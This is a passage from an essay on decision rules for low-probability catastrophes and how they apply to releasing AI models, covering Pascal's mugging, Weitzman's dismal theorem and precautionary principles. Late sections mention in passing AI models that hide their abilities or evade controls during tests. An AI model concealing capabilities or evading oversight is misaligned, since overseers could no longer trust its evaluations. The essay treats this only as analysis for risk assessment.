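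The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", under which a claim that one person can affect a huge number of others loses credibility in proportion to that number. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that such a penalty might lead people to dismiss claims that are probable enough to deserve attention. Leaders of nuclear-armed states can affect billions of lives, and a rule that made this almost impossible to believe would serve them badly.

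Pascal might also answer that a second magician could reward him just as lavishly for refusing. If the two chances are equal, they cancel out. In a box case, this would happen only if leaving the box shut carried the same very small chance of a comparable disaster as opening it. With stakes this large, even a slight difference between the two chances is enough to decide the choice.

Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. This is sensible, since a person who gets even one such estimate in a million badly wrong has little reason to act on a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. But the problem remains, because Pascal still has to decide what the corrected estimate should be.

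*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives the mugger an argument that doesn't rely on magic. He meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and suggests that the descendant buy him a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act changes the course of humanity.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the alternatives to expected value also have unwelcome implications. They imagine a dying person with a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. This seems an excellent trade, and the devil then offers another on the same terms, and then another.

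| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each ticket looks better than the one before, but someone who makes all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

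If a theory counts every trade in the series as an improvement, and the last ticket as better than the first, it is reckless, which is Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical. On such a theory, a gamble is better than any given sure gain, however small the probability of winning, if the prize is large enough. On a timid theory, at least one trade is not an improvement, which means that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to accept that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. That gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

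The same paradox arises with losses. A 99.9% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred deaths seems worse again. Anyone who agrees at each of 50,000 such steps and accepts transitivity must prefer one certain death to a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of 10^50,000 deaths.

Timidity rules out some improvements, although it sounds sensible. Beckstead and Thomas describe a rescue mechanism with a 10% chance of operating and saving 1,000 lives. A redesigned version is just as likely to operate, but when it does, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly an improvement. The next redesign changes those numbers to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory about saving lives implies that at some point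 a change of this kind should be rejected, even though, if the mechanism operates, the change almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

Recklessness also has strange results. Under weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite reward. A reckless theory can also imply that a gamble is better than every one of its possible prizes, unless the theory violates another principle that is even harder to doubt.

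The strict form of the trilemma requires payoffs that can grow without limit, but the human future may be very large and still finite. If the loss stopped growing at 10^16 lives, the devil's chain would end after sixteen steps at a probability of 98.4%, and it would not be reckless to worry about a loss that likely. But even with this limit, maximizing expected value would justify sacrificing almost 10,000 lives with certainty to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^16.

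### The dismal theorem

Pandora, the searcher in Weitzman's earlier work, could ignore the low end of a box's rewards. Thirty years later, Weitzman gave the low end far more importance. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) proves what he calls a dismal theorem about catastrophes whose likelihood people have to estimate from limited experience.

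Suppose an economist wants to predict how much people will consume in two hundred years. If the possible outcomes followed a bell curve and she knew its spread, extreme losses would be so improbable that she could ignore them. In practice she must estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than they suggest. Once she allows for that, the probability of an extreme loss falls much more slowly as the loss grows. Statisticians call this a fat tail.

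At the same time, each unit of consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer. With a curvature γ of 2, as in the middle row of Jones's table, a unit is worth four times as much when consumption halves. Weitzman measures losses on a logarithmic scale, on which a 485-million-fold fall in consumption is twice as bad as a 22,000-fold fall. With a fat tail, the larger fall might be a thousand times less likely. But an extra unit of consumption would be worth 485 million times more after the larger fall than after the smaller one, so the larger fall adds more to the total. The same holds for still larger falls, so the sum grows without limit. More observations make the probabilities fall faster, but no finite number makes them fall fast enough to keep the sum finite. Expected utility is minus infinity, and society should be willing to give up almost anything now to secure a little more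 consumption in the future.

Weitzman acknowledges that the infinity is easy to remove, and he removes it by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The floor depends on how highly society values its own survival. If society values survival at 1,000 times its consumption, a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe justifies giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid it. If the multiple is 100, the figure is about 33%. Nobody knows the right multiple, so the answer, though now finite, depends mostly on a guess. Weitzman makes the same complaint about analysts who cut off the tail at a convenient point.

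The best-known reply is *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He first objects to the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose the world could deflect an asteroid that might wipe out humanity for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^-1,000,000. Societies tolerate tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive, and Nordhaus thinks a realistic theory should treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

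His other main objection is that a fat tail makes the expected value of extra consumption infinite only if it is fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. To estimate how fat such tails are, Nordhaus studied falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many of them due to wars and swings in commodity prices. He measures fatness by a number that is lower for fatter tails, and his estimates run from about 2.3 to 4.5. At a round figure of 3, γ would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to be infinite, which he considers higher than the risk aversion normally observed. His data are good evidence about national economic disasters but poor evidence about the end of civilisation, because the rest of the world carried on each time a country collapsed.

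Nordhaus also points out that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not compare policies. For example, if the worst asteroids are too large to deflect, they add the same loss to every option and cancel out when the options are compared. An infinite expected loss from opening the box is a reason to keep it shut only if keeping it shut avoids the loss. Weitzman himself asks how to weigh the fat tail of climate change against the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

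Weitzman's argument remains useful for AI because it explains when people can trust a low estimate of a catastrophe's probability. He worries less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits, and less about genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already occurred in nature. There is no comparable record for machines more capable than people. His 2009 list of possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", although his intuition was that climate change was more critical.

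### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct solution is to set a threshold and treat every probability below it as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and people do something similar whenever they cross a road. With a threshold of one in 100,000, Pascal would keep his wallet, because he would treat the chance that the mugger is telling the truth as zero.

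The threshold is hard to choose. If it were one in 100,000, a developer could ignore Häggström's one-in-a-million model, despite an expected loss of 8,000 lives among people now alive, but if it were one in a billion, the developer would have to count it. No fact about the world makes either number the right one. Weitzman also objects to setting probabilities to exactly zero because they are small and imprecise.

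A threshold also fails when someone divides a large risk into small ones. Suppose developers make 10,000 releases, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The risk from each release is below the threshold of one in 100,000, so every developer ignores it, but the chance of catastrophe over the series is about 1%. Describing a single risk in more detail has the same effect. Someone could divide a 1% chance of disaster into 2,000 slightly different disasters, each with a probability of one in 200,000, and ignore them all.

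Beckstead and Thomas repair the second fault with a rule called tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. All 2,000 disasters fall at the same end of the ranking, so describing them separately no longer causes them to be ignored. The rule still has absurd results near the threshold. A developer following it would accept a chance of killing everyone that is just below the threshold to avoid a chance of killing one person that is just above it. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of the 10,000 separate releases unless developers apply it to the whole series at once.

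Discounting may not have the effect its supporters want. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people can ignore very small probabilities, which protects them from muggers, and still give great weight to the far future.

### Putting a limit on value

We could instead keep the probabilities and limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If no reward could be worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's best offer would have an expected value of one ten-thousandth of a happy day, and Pascal could refuse it without ignoring the small probability that the mugger would deliver.

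Limiting the value of the future can greatly raise the acceptable risk. In the running example, the present world is worth 100 and the benefit 50. When 10^16 future people counted in full and the benefit went only to people now alive, the highest acceptable risk was about one in 2.5 million. If future lives could never raise the world's total value above 1,000, the highest acceptable risk would be 50/1,050, or just under 5%. With a limit of 10,000, it would be about 0.5%. As with Weitzman's floor, the result depends mostly on the limit chosen.

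Jones's ceiling on the value of a year of life is a limit of this kind. A ceiling is plausible for how much good money can do one person, but much less plausible for the number of people who live or die, since the billionth death in a disaster is as bad for the person who dies as the first.

Beckstead and Thomas show that putting an upper limit on value can have odd results. Suppose that ten billion extra years of happy life bring a person very close to the limit. One coin toss offers those years for heads and an hour of misery for tails, while another offers 10^80 years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The first toss can be better, because the extra years in the second add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. The value of helping people now can also depend on whether life went well long ago in distant galaxies, because a universe already close to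 the limit has little room to improve.

Even if value is bounded, long shots can still determine the best policy. In another of their examples, the citizens of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations suffered horribly and hid it. If the records are right, the world is already near the upper limit of value, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. The best policy may then be one that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

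### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to expected value for people who care about the spread of a gamble's results as well as their average. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains the method. The method starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. A risk function r gives the weight from the probability of doing at least that well. The function rises steadily from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(x) = x, the method is the same as expected value. A cautious person uses a function that lies below that line, such as r(x) = x².

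In the running example, the worst outcome of opening the box is worth 0, and the only improvement is a world worth 150, with probability 1 − p. A person who squares the probability of success should open the box if

(1 − p)² × 150 > 100.

That requires 1 − p to be at least 0.816, so the highest acceptable risk is about 18%, compared with 33% under expected value. At a risk of 20%, the expected value of opening is 120, but the risk-weighted value is 96, so the cautious owner leaves the box shut.

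The same weighting cuts Jones's limit for 10% growth at γ = 2 from 4.9% to about 2.5%, and his limit with longer lives from 29% to about 16%. The weighting has less effect when leaving the box shut is also dangerous, because it then applies to both options. If leaving the box shut carries a 10% risk of catastrophe that a safe opening would remove, the limit falls from 40% to about 26%. If removing that risk is the only benefit of opening the box, the limit is 10% with or without the weighting.

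Buchak's theory reasonably explains why a careful person might refuse a gamble with a good average, but it does not solve the problem of tiny probabilities. Squaring the chance of success roughly doubles the weight of a very small risk, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe counts about as much as a two-in-a-million catastrophe would without the squaring. In the mugger's case, Pascal's 1 in 10^16 becomes 1 in 10^32, which makes the offer a bad bet only until the mugger promises more than 10^32 days. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that risk weighting still leads to recklessness unless utility also has an upper limit. A function that gave no weight to anything short of certainty would stop the mugger, but it would amount to maximin, the rule of judging each option only by its worst outcome.

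Risk aversion can also favour a catastrophe such as extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers what follows if people who care about the long future give extra weight to its worst possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the future is worth 100 and a 30% chance that it is full of suffering and worth −100. Its expected value is 40, while extinction is worth 0. If a risk-averse person squares the 70% chance of the good future, it counts as only 0.49, and the future is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, which is slightly worse than extinction. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very risk-averse person might do better to try to prevent the bad futures than to cause extinction. That is right if such work has a fair chance of success. The example still shows that risk aversion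 favours keeping the box shut only if the catastrophe inside is the worst thing that could happen.

### Vast but unlikely benefits

Tiny probabilities can support recklessness about AI just as well as caution, though people usually cite them as a reason for caution. Suppose the box in the running example has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe. Opening it then has an expected value of 75, compared with 100 for leaving it shut. Now add a one-in-a-billion chance that the contents lead to a civilisation spread across the galaxies, worth 100 billion on the same scale. This raises the expected value of opening the box by 100, to 175. Judged by expected value, the owner should now open it, despite the even chance of destroying the world.

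An opponent can add a one-in-a-billion chance that the same civilisation will arise only if the box stays shut, and the two chances cancel. If one side then raises its figure to two in a billion, that side wins. The 50% risk, the only number for which there might be evidence, no longer affects the answer. Anyone who calls concern about extinction a Pascal's mugging should therefore be equally suspicious of arguments for haste that rest on humanity's remote chance of settling galaxies.

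### Is the risk from AI tiny?

Many people who warn about AI put the risk at several per cent or more, so their argument does not depend on how these puzzles are resolved. At 2%, with eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 160 million lives, not counting future generations. A rule that ignores probabilities below about one in 100,000 would still count this risk, and squaring the chance of success would give it more weight.

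Others have serious arguments that the true figure is far smaller. For AI to cause extinction, developers must build systems much more capable than people, the systems must have aims that conflict with human survival, safeguards must fail, human resistance must fail too, and nobody must survive. If each of these five steps has one chance in ten, the risk is one in 100,000. That is 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and a technology that sped up medicine could plausibly save more. At that level of risk, the case against release depends on counting a vast number of future people and trusting expected value even when the probability is very small. Sceptics can fairly compare that reasoning to Pascal's mugging. They also doubt that the higher estimates measure anything, since there is no record of other civilisations building advanced AI from which to calculate how often it ends in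 extinction. In 2010, Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" with asteroids among the exotic possibilities.

The result of the five-step calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, however. The steps are not independent, because a system capable enough to get past its safeguards is also more likely to overcome resistance. If the first step has a probability of one in ten, and each of the other four has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about one in 160. The sceptic also has to allow for being wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that the risk is negligible, but sees a 1% chance that people who put it at 5% are right, should estimate it at about one in 2,000.

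A sceptic may object that Bostrom's mugger makes the same argument when he reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible. The objection has some force, since a person who gave 1% to every alarming theory would have no time for anything but responding to them. Whether the higher estimate deserves even 1% depends on the reasons for it. The mugger's evidence is his pale face and black clothes, while the warnings about AI come partly from people who build the systems and give reasons that others can check.

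Very small probabilities also come up when the question is about one person's choice or one product. A single release may add only a few chances in a million to the total risk, and a single researcher may remove even less. EA Forum's article argues that working on such risks is no more a case of Pascal's mugging than voting is. One vote almost never decides an election, but many people think it worth casting because the result affects millions. The comparison is sound as long as the total risk is substantial. If AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, spread equally across 10,000 decisions, each decision adds about two in a million. If the people making those decisions each ignored their own share because it was so small, together they would ignore the whole 2%.

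## Precautionary rules and their critics

Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a serious threat before anyone can show how likely it is, or sometimes even that it exists. Expected value, thresholds and risk weighting, by contrast, all start from a probability. Precautionary principles grew out of environmental and health regulation, where officials had often waited for proof of harm. By the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

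The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural because people have proposed many precautionary rules for different purposes. Some are rules for choosing an act. Others concern what to assume while evidence is missing, or who has to prove what before a decision. They give different answers about whether to open the box, so a critic who refutes one may not have refuted the others.

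### Rio, Wingspread and the burden of proof

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By the same reasoning, the owner of the box can't skip safeguards just because nobody has proved the box dangerous, but he can still open it if he takes cost-effective precautions. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) finds it hard not to see this as a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before cost-effective action. The principle does rule out the argument that AI risk deserves no attention until somebody demonstrates it.

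A stronger version of the precautionary principle came out of a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, so anyone who wants to release a technology would have to make the case that it is safe. They also asked for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed, and for a comparison with every alternative, including doing nothing.

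In ordinary regulation, opponents of an activity must show to some standard that it is harmful before the state bans it. If the burden of proof is reversed, proponents must show to some standard that it is safe before the state allows it. Critics often take this as a demand for absolute proof of safety, which would stop all progress, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception. The reversal matters most when evidence is scarce, because then neither side can meet its standard and the side with the burden loses. For a technology that may be a great benefit or a catastrophe, the choice of who has the burden may therefore determine whether it is released.

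The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about risks. A company has a reason not to look for problems if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, but it has a reason to investigate if it needs approval. Under one compromise, opponents would first have to present some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents would then have to supply information about the activity to get it approved.

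Other rules concern whether to risk a false alarm, which leaves a harmless box unopened, or a missed danger, which lets the catastrophe out. Scientists usually guard more against false alarms, because a false claim can mislead later research, but several philosophers argue that regulators should guard more against missed dangers. Toxicologists already do something similar when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100. They can do this without believing that people are a hundred times more sensitive. In the running example, where the present world is worth 100 and the benefit 50, dividing by 100 would lower the break-even limit from one in three to one in 300.

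### Maximin

The simplest precautionary rule for choosing between options is maximin, which picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. If leaving the box shut is safe, the worst outcome of doing so is the present world, worth 100. The worst outcome of opening it is worth 0, so the box stays shut. Neither the size of the gift nor the probability of catastrophe makes a difference. The box would stay shut even if it offered a cure for every disease with a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe, which is why hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for all decisions.

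The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on work by John Rawls, defends maximin when four conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects have outcomes nobody could accept, and the outcomes considered are realistic. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

For the box, most of the disagreement is about the condition on gains. The taxi passenger in Häggström's example cares little about saving five minutes, but someone with a fatal disease may care enormously about what is in the box. The guaranteed minimum, in which she dies as expected, is unacceptable to her. Some defenders answer that even a large gain counts for little beside certain outcomes, which are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This reply assumes the answer to the question in dispute,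 which is whether any gain could outweigh a small risk of extinction.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. This is an objection to treating his principle as the core of all precaution, but not to using it where its conditions hold.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues for special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He calls this related rule the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers how far maximin can support such a rule for AI. He worries that under Gardiner's conditions the advice is trivial, because anyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown likelihood.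 Removing the worst cases from AI would mean giving up far more, including large gains in money, health and safety.

Sunstein therefore asks how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits compared with a ban, and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but a society that can easily absorb the loss should probably allow the technology. If the worst case were mass death and the two options offered similar gains, he would follow maximin. This test needs only a rough idea of the stakes, which people may have even when they can't estimate the odds. It gives no clear answer when both the gain and the loss are enormous, as in the referendum on superintelligence. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule covers the hardest cases. He still thinks strong protective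 measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he is willing to risk taking too many precautions.

Economists have long objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people know the probabilities, while maximin is for people who don't. His reply is weaker if people know a rough range. If they know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin ignores useful information. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases worst-case rules on aversion to risk rather than on discomfort with unknown odds, and describes versions that give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. Squaring the chance of success, which lowered the limit in the running example from 33% to 18%, has the same effect.

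Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a person gets and the best he could have had, given how things turned out. The owner's regret is 50 if he leaves a safe box shut and 100 if he opens a deadly one. Minimax regret picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so he leaves the box shut. Under this rule, he should open it only if the benefit is worth more than the entire present world, which is also what expected value recommends at even odds. Some economists prefer minimax regret to maximin because it counts missed benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case, while minimax regret can recommend an option with a worse worst case than the alternative.

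### Taleb's ruin rule

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, defend a much stricter rule but apply it to far fewer cases. They distinguish harm from ruin. A gambler who loses a week's wages has suffered harm but can earn more, whereas losing everything would be ruin because he could no longer play. For a species, ruin means extinction. The rule excludes risks that mostly threaten the person taking them and covers only ruin that would spread through a whole society or the planet. Anyone proposing an act suspected of risking such ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe. In all other cases, precaution is one consideration among others, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is appropriate.

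They reject cost-benefit analysis where ruin is possible because they measure harm by the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any probability of it above zero outweighs any finite gain. They also argue that experience is a poor guide, because evidence of ruin comes too late to act on, and that a society that accepts one small risk of ruin as a one-off will have the same reason to accept the next.

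Taleb and colleagues decide whether the precautionary rule covers a technology by looking at how damage would spread rather than how likely it is. They class nuclear power as a comparatively limited danger and genetically modified crops as a global one. By this test, releasing a model's weights is a more serious concern than running the model only on its developer's computers, because copies can spread everywhere and nobody can recall them. The rule would also cover a model that stays on those computers if it could cause human extinction.

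The argument from infinity is the weakest part of the case. If ruin is infinitely bad because its effects last forever, a benefit that lasts just as long should be infinitely good, and AI might bring such benefits, for example by ending other threats to human survival. Comparing the two infinities would settle nothing. Taleb and colleagues make a better argument when they claim that policy makers have a duty to protect society as a whole from catastrophe. A person can believe that officials may not risk everyone's survival without believing that extinction is infinitely bad.

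Their main example also looks weaker now. By 2024, Sunstein thought that genetically modified crops and nuclear power looked badly out of date as cases for worst-case rules, and he took this as a warning about applying such rules to particular technologies. Taleb and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, arguing that a harmless record can't rule out ruin. They are right, but if neither experience nor experiment can show that a technology is safe, near-certainty may be impossible for any new technology that spreads worldwide.

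### When the shut box is dangerous too

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that regulation, inaction and every step in between create some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all and leads "in no direction at all."

He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the dangers of a new technology stand out more than the deaths it might prevent. They also tend to believe nature is benign. Applied to AI, this would mean that people see a death caused by a model as the result of a decision, but a death from a disease that a model might have cured as natural.

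Peterson, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has proposed ruling out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some minimum. If keeping the box shut is safe, this rule excludes only opening it. If nuclear war could also end the world while the box stays shut, the rule excludes both options and leaves the owner with none. The table compares the rules in the running example, assuming in the last column that a safe opening would remove the outside danger.

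| Rule | If the shut box is safe | If the shut box may also end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Keep shut | No answer, because the worst outcomes are equal |
| Maximin, with ties broken by the next-worst outcome | Keep shut | Open |
| Minimax regret | Keep shut | Open |
| Peterson's list | Keep shut | Reject both |
| Taleb's ruin rule | Keep shut | Reject both |

None of these verdicts depends on the size of the two dangers. If opening the box carried a 90% risk of extinction and leaving it closed carried a 0.1% risk, two of the rules would still favour opening it. Taleb's rule can be partly defended, because it treats natural hazards as having practically no chance of ending life on Earth, and life has survived them for billions of years. This defence doesn't extend to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which have no such record.

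The philosopher Daniel Steel offers the most useful reply. He requires any version of the principle to be consistent, so it must not also recommend against its own precaution. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to block a model's release, it is also enough to block withholding the model. The rule must therefore require better evidence, though Steel would raise the standard only as far as needed for consistency. An argument against withholding would need evidence that it would lead to a catastrophe that release would have prevented. Aaronson's guess that AI might avert about as many catastrophes as it causes would not be enough, but someone with a better-supported case that AI will prevent nuclear war or pandemics could use Steel's rule to argue for release.

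Steel also requires efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome precaution that meets the safety target. If limited access would make a model safe enough, his rule would not support a complete ban.

### Bare possibilities

A rule against anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe would ban nearly everything. The philosopher Neil Manson compares such a rule to Pascal's wager, which fails if a different God might punish people for believing only to avoid future harm. Similarly, banning a dangerous technology might itself lead to disaster in some unforeseen way.

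Defenders answer that the danger must be plausible. The philosopher Hopster notes that this requirement goes by several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes. The bioethicist David Resnik proposes judging plausibility by whether there are scientific arguments for the threat, such as a close precedent or a good fit with what scientists already know. On this view, a threat can be plausible even if it is extremely unlikely. This differs from ignoring every probability below a fixed number, which was one answer to Pascal's mugging. It also suits AI better, because people can examine an argument about how a model might escape control even if they can't estimate the probability.

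Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that a plausibility requirement doesn't remove the difficulty. If a threat to all of humanity is serious enough to justify some study, it seems serious enough to justify more, and the same argument applies after each round until no resources are left. Häggström has replied that people who worry about such risks ask only for a moderate effort. Munthe asks what justifies stopping there, given how bad they say the outcome would be. Sunstein describes a similar problem, in which a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes spends everything on the first and has nothing left for ordinary disasters with a 90% chance of happening.

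One of Munthe's answers is that if a "good enough" option exists, people should be willing to give up far more to avoid anything riskier. For AI, that option might be a narrower system that helps discover drugs but can't act on its own. This is a reasonable stopping point, although healthy people and dying people may disagree about what is good enough. Munthe slightly prefers a more pragmatic way of limiting how much people sacrifice for precaution.

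### The impossibility results

In 2006, Peterson proved that some precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other plausible requirements on choice. Stewart restates and extends these results in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024).

One version ranks acts only by their chance of catastrophe. Suppose that two boxes each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. Box A has a 90% chance of holding a cure and a 9% chance of being empty, while for box B these chances are reversed. This version treats the boxes as equally good, but box A is obviously better. The version also contradicts Peterson's other requirement, that an act improves when a bad outcome becomes less likely, all else being equal. A defender can avoid the contradiction by using the ordinary benefits to break ties, but the resulting rule is extreme, because even a tiny difference in the risk of catastrophe outweighs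 any benefit.

Peterson therefore also studied a milder precautionary rule. It favours the safer of two acts only if their fatal outcomes are equally bad, both have a non-negligible chance of occurring, and one act is "sufficiently more likely" to be fatal. He thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject this rule. But it conflicts with the requirement that better odds of a good outcome rather than a mediocre one can exactly balance some non-negligible rise in the chance of catastrophe.

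Defenders objected to the trade-off requirement. Steel argued that people who can only sort outcomes into rough classes, such as "good" and "excellent", can't specify exact trade-offs. Thomas Boyer-Kassem, another critic of Peterson's argument, held that fatal and non-fatal outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. He also thought Peterson assumed too much knowledge of likelihoods.

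Stewart's proof does not need these assumptions. It allows for likelihoods that cannot be compared, and it does not require the chooser to rank all the options, only to identify at least one acceptable option in any set. Instead of an exact balance, Stewart assumes that in at least one pair of options, one is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe but still acceptable. Even this assumption contradicts the milder rule, so deep uncertainty and incommensurable values are not by themselves enough to defend the rule.

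Stated this generally, the conflict is almost obvious, because the rule never allows the sufficiently more dangerous option and the other requirement allows it at least once. The theorem shows that a defender of the rule must believe that no benefit could ever justify a large enough increase in the risk, but it does not show that this belief is irrational. Stefánsson considers the belief too implausible for serious discussion, and points out that most people support AI research for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better diagnoses, even though the research plausibly raises the chance of catastrophe. Their support is weak evidence that they accept the added risk for the sake of the benefits, since many of them may not believe in the danger.

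Stefánsson's own results are more troubling for a moderate defender, who accepts some trade-offs. Suppose a regulator lets benefits outweigh an increase in risk of up to half a percentage point but rejects any larger increase, whatever the benefits. A developer proposes ten changes to a model, each of which adds a tenth of a point to the risk and brings a medical advance. The regulator counts each change as an improvement. But all ten together add a full point, so the regulator must also prefer the original model to the final one. The regulator's preferences are therefore intransitive, as in the devil's series of tickets.

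The regulator could instead ignore any total risk below a threshold of, say, 1%. That keeps transitivity, but two models with a risk of 0.6% each may each pass alone but exceed the threshold together. As Stefánsson notes, the regulator would then have to assess together every product that will ever come up, which nobody can do. A practical substitute is to set a total allowance of risk and divide it among products, though this means rejecting some that would have been worthwhile.

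Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The chooser first keeps only the options that are best under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses a precautionary rule to choose among them. In the running example, the break-even risk is one in three. If reasonable estimates of the risk run from 1% to 10%, opening is best under all of them, so the owner opens the box. If they run from 10% to 50%, they disagree about which option is best, so both options remain, and the owner follows maximin and keeps the box shut.

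### What the burden of proof would demand of a developer

If leaving the box shut is safe, unqualified maximin, Peterson's list and Taleb's rule all forbid opening it, and so does Gardiner's rule if people care little about what they might gain by opening it. If leaving it shut could also end in catastrophe, maximin no longer forbids opening it, while Peterson's list and Taleb's rule forbid both options. The Rio and Wingspread versions and Steel's rule could allow opening it after more safeguards or better evidence. For AI, Wingspread's burden of proof would change current practice the most, because developers now largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough.

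A developer with that burden would first need a standard to meet. Requiring near-certainty that a model can't contribute to a catastrophe would probably rule out open weights for any frontier model, because no one can foresee every use of a file that anyone can alter. A limit such as a 1% risk is easier to state but hard to demonstrate. If all releases carried the same independent risk, a developer would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1%, and about three million to show that it was below one in a million. No developer can collect that record, so the case would have to rest on how the model works and what it is unable to do. For example, a developer might show that a model fails at every step needed to build a weapon, even after experts have tried to draw out its full ability. This evidence is persuasive for a weak model, but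 much less so for a model capable enough to hide what it can do.

Somebody other than the developer would also have to judge the evidence, since a company that sets its own standard and assesses its own results bears almost no burden of proof. The assessment would need to cover internal use and limited releases as well. If the burden is shared, opponents of release must contribute some evidence of serious harm, such as a test in which a similar model evaded its controls. They would have to show more than that catastrophe is possible, but would not have to prove that it is likely.

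## When the probability is not known

A developer who must show that a risk is below 1% needs an estimate of p, but a new technology has no record to calculate one from. The right response depends on how little people know about the risk.

### Chapman's two boxes

David Chapman describes two degrees of ignorance in *Probability and radical uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong. His blue box takes a dollar and sometimes pays back two. The chance of a payout is fixed, but the player knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9. The average of that range is 0.45, so a single play returns 90 cents on average and is a bad bet.

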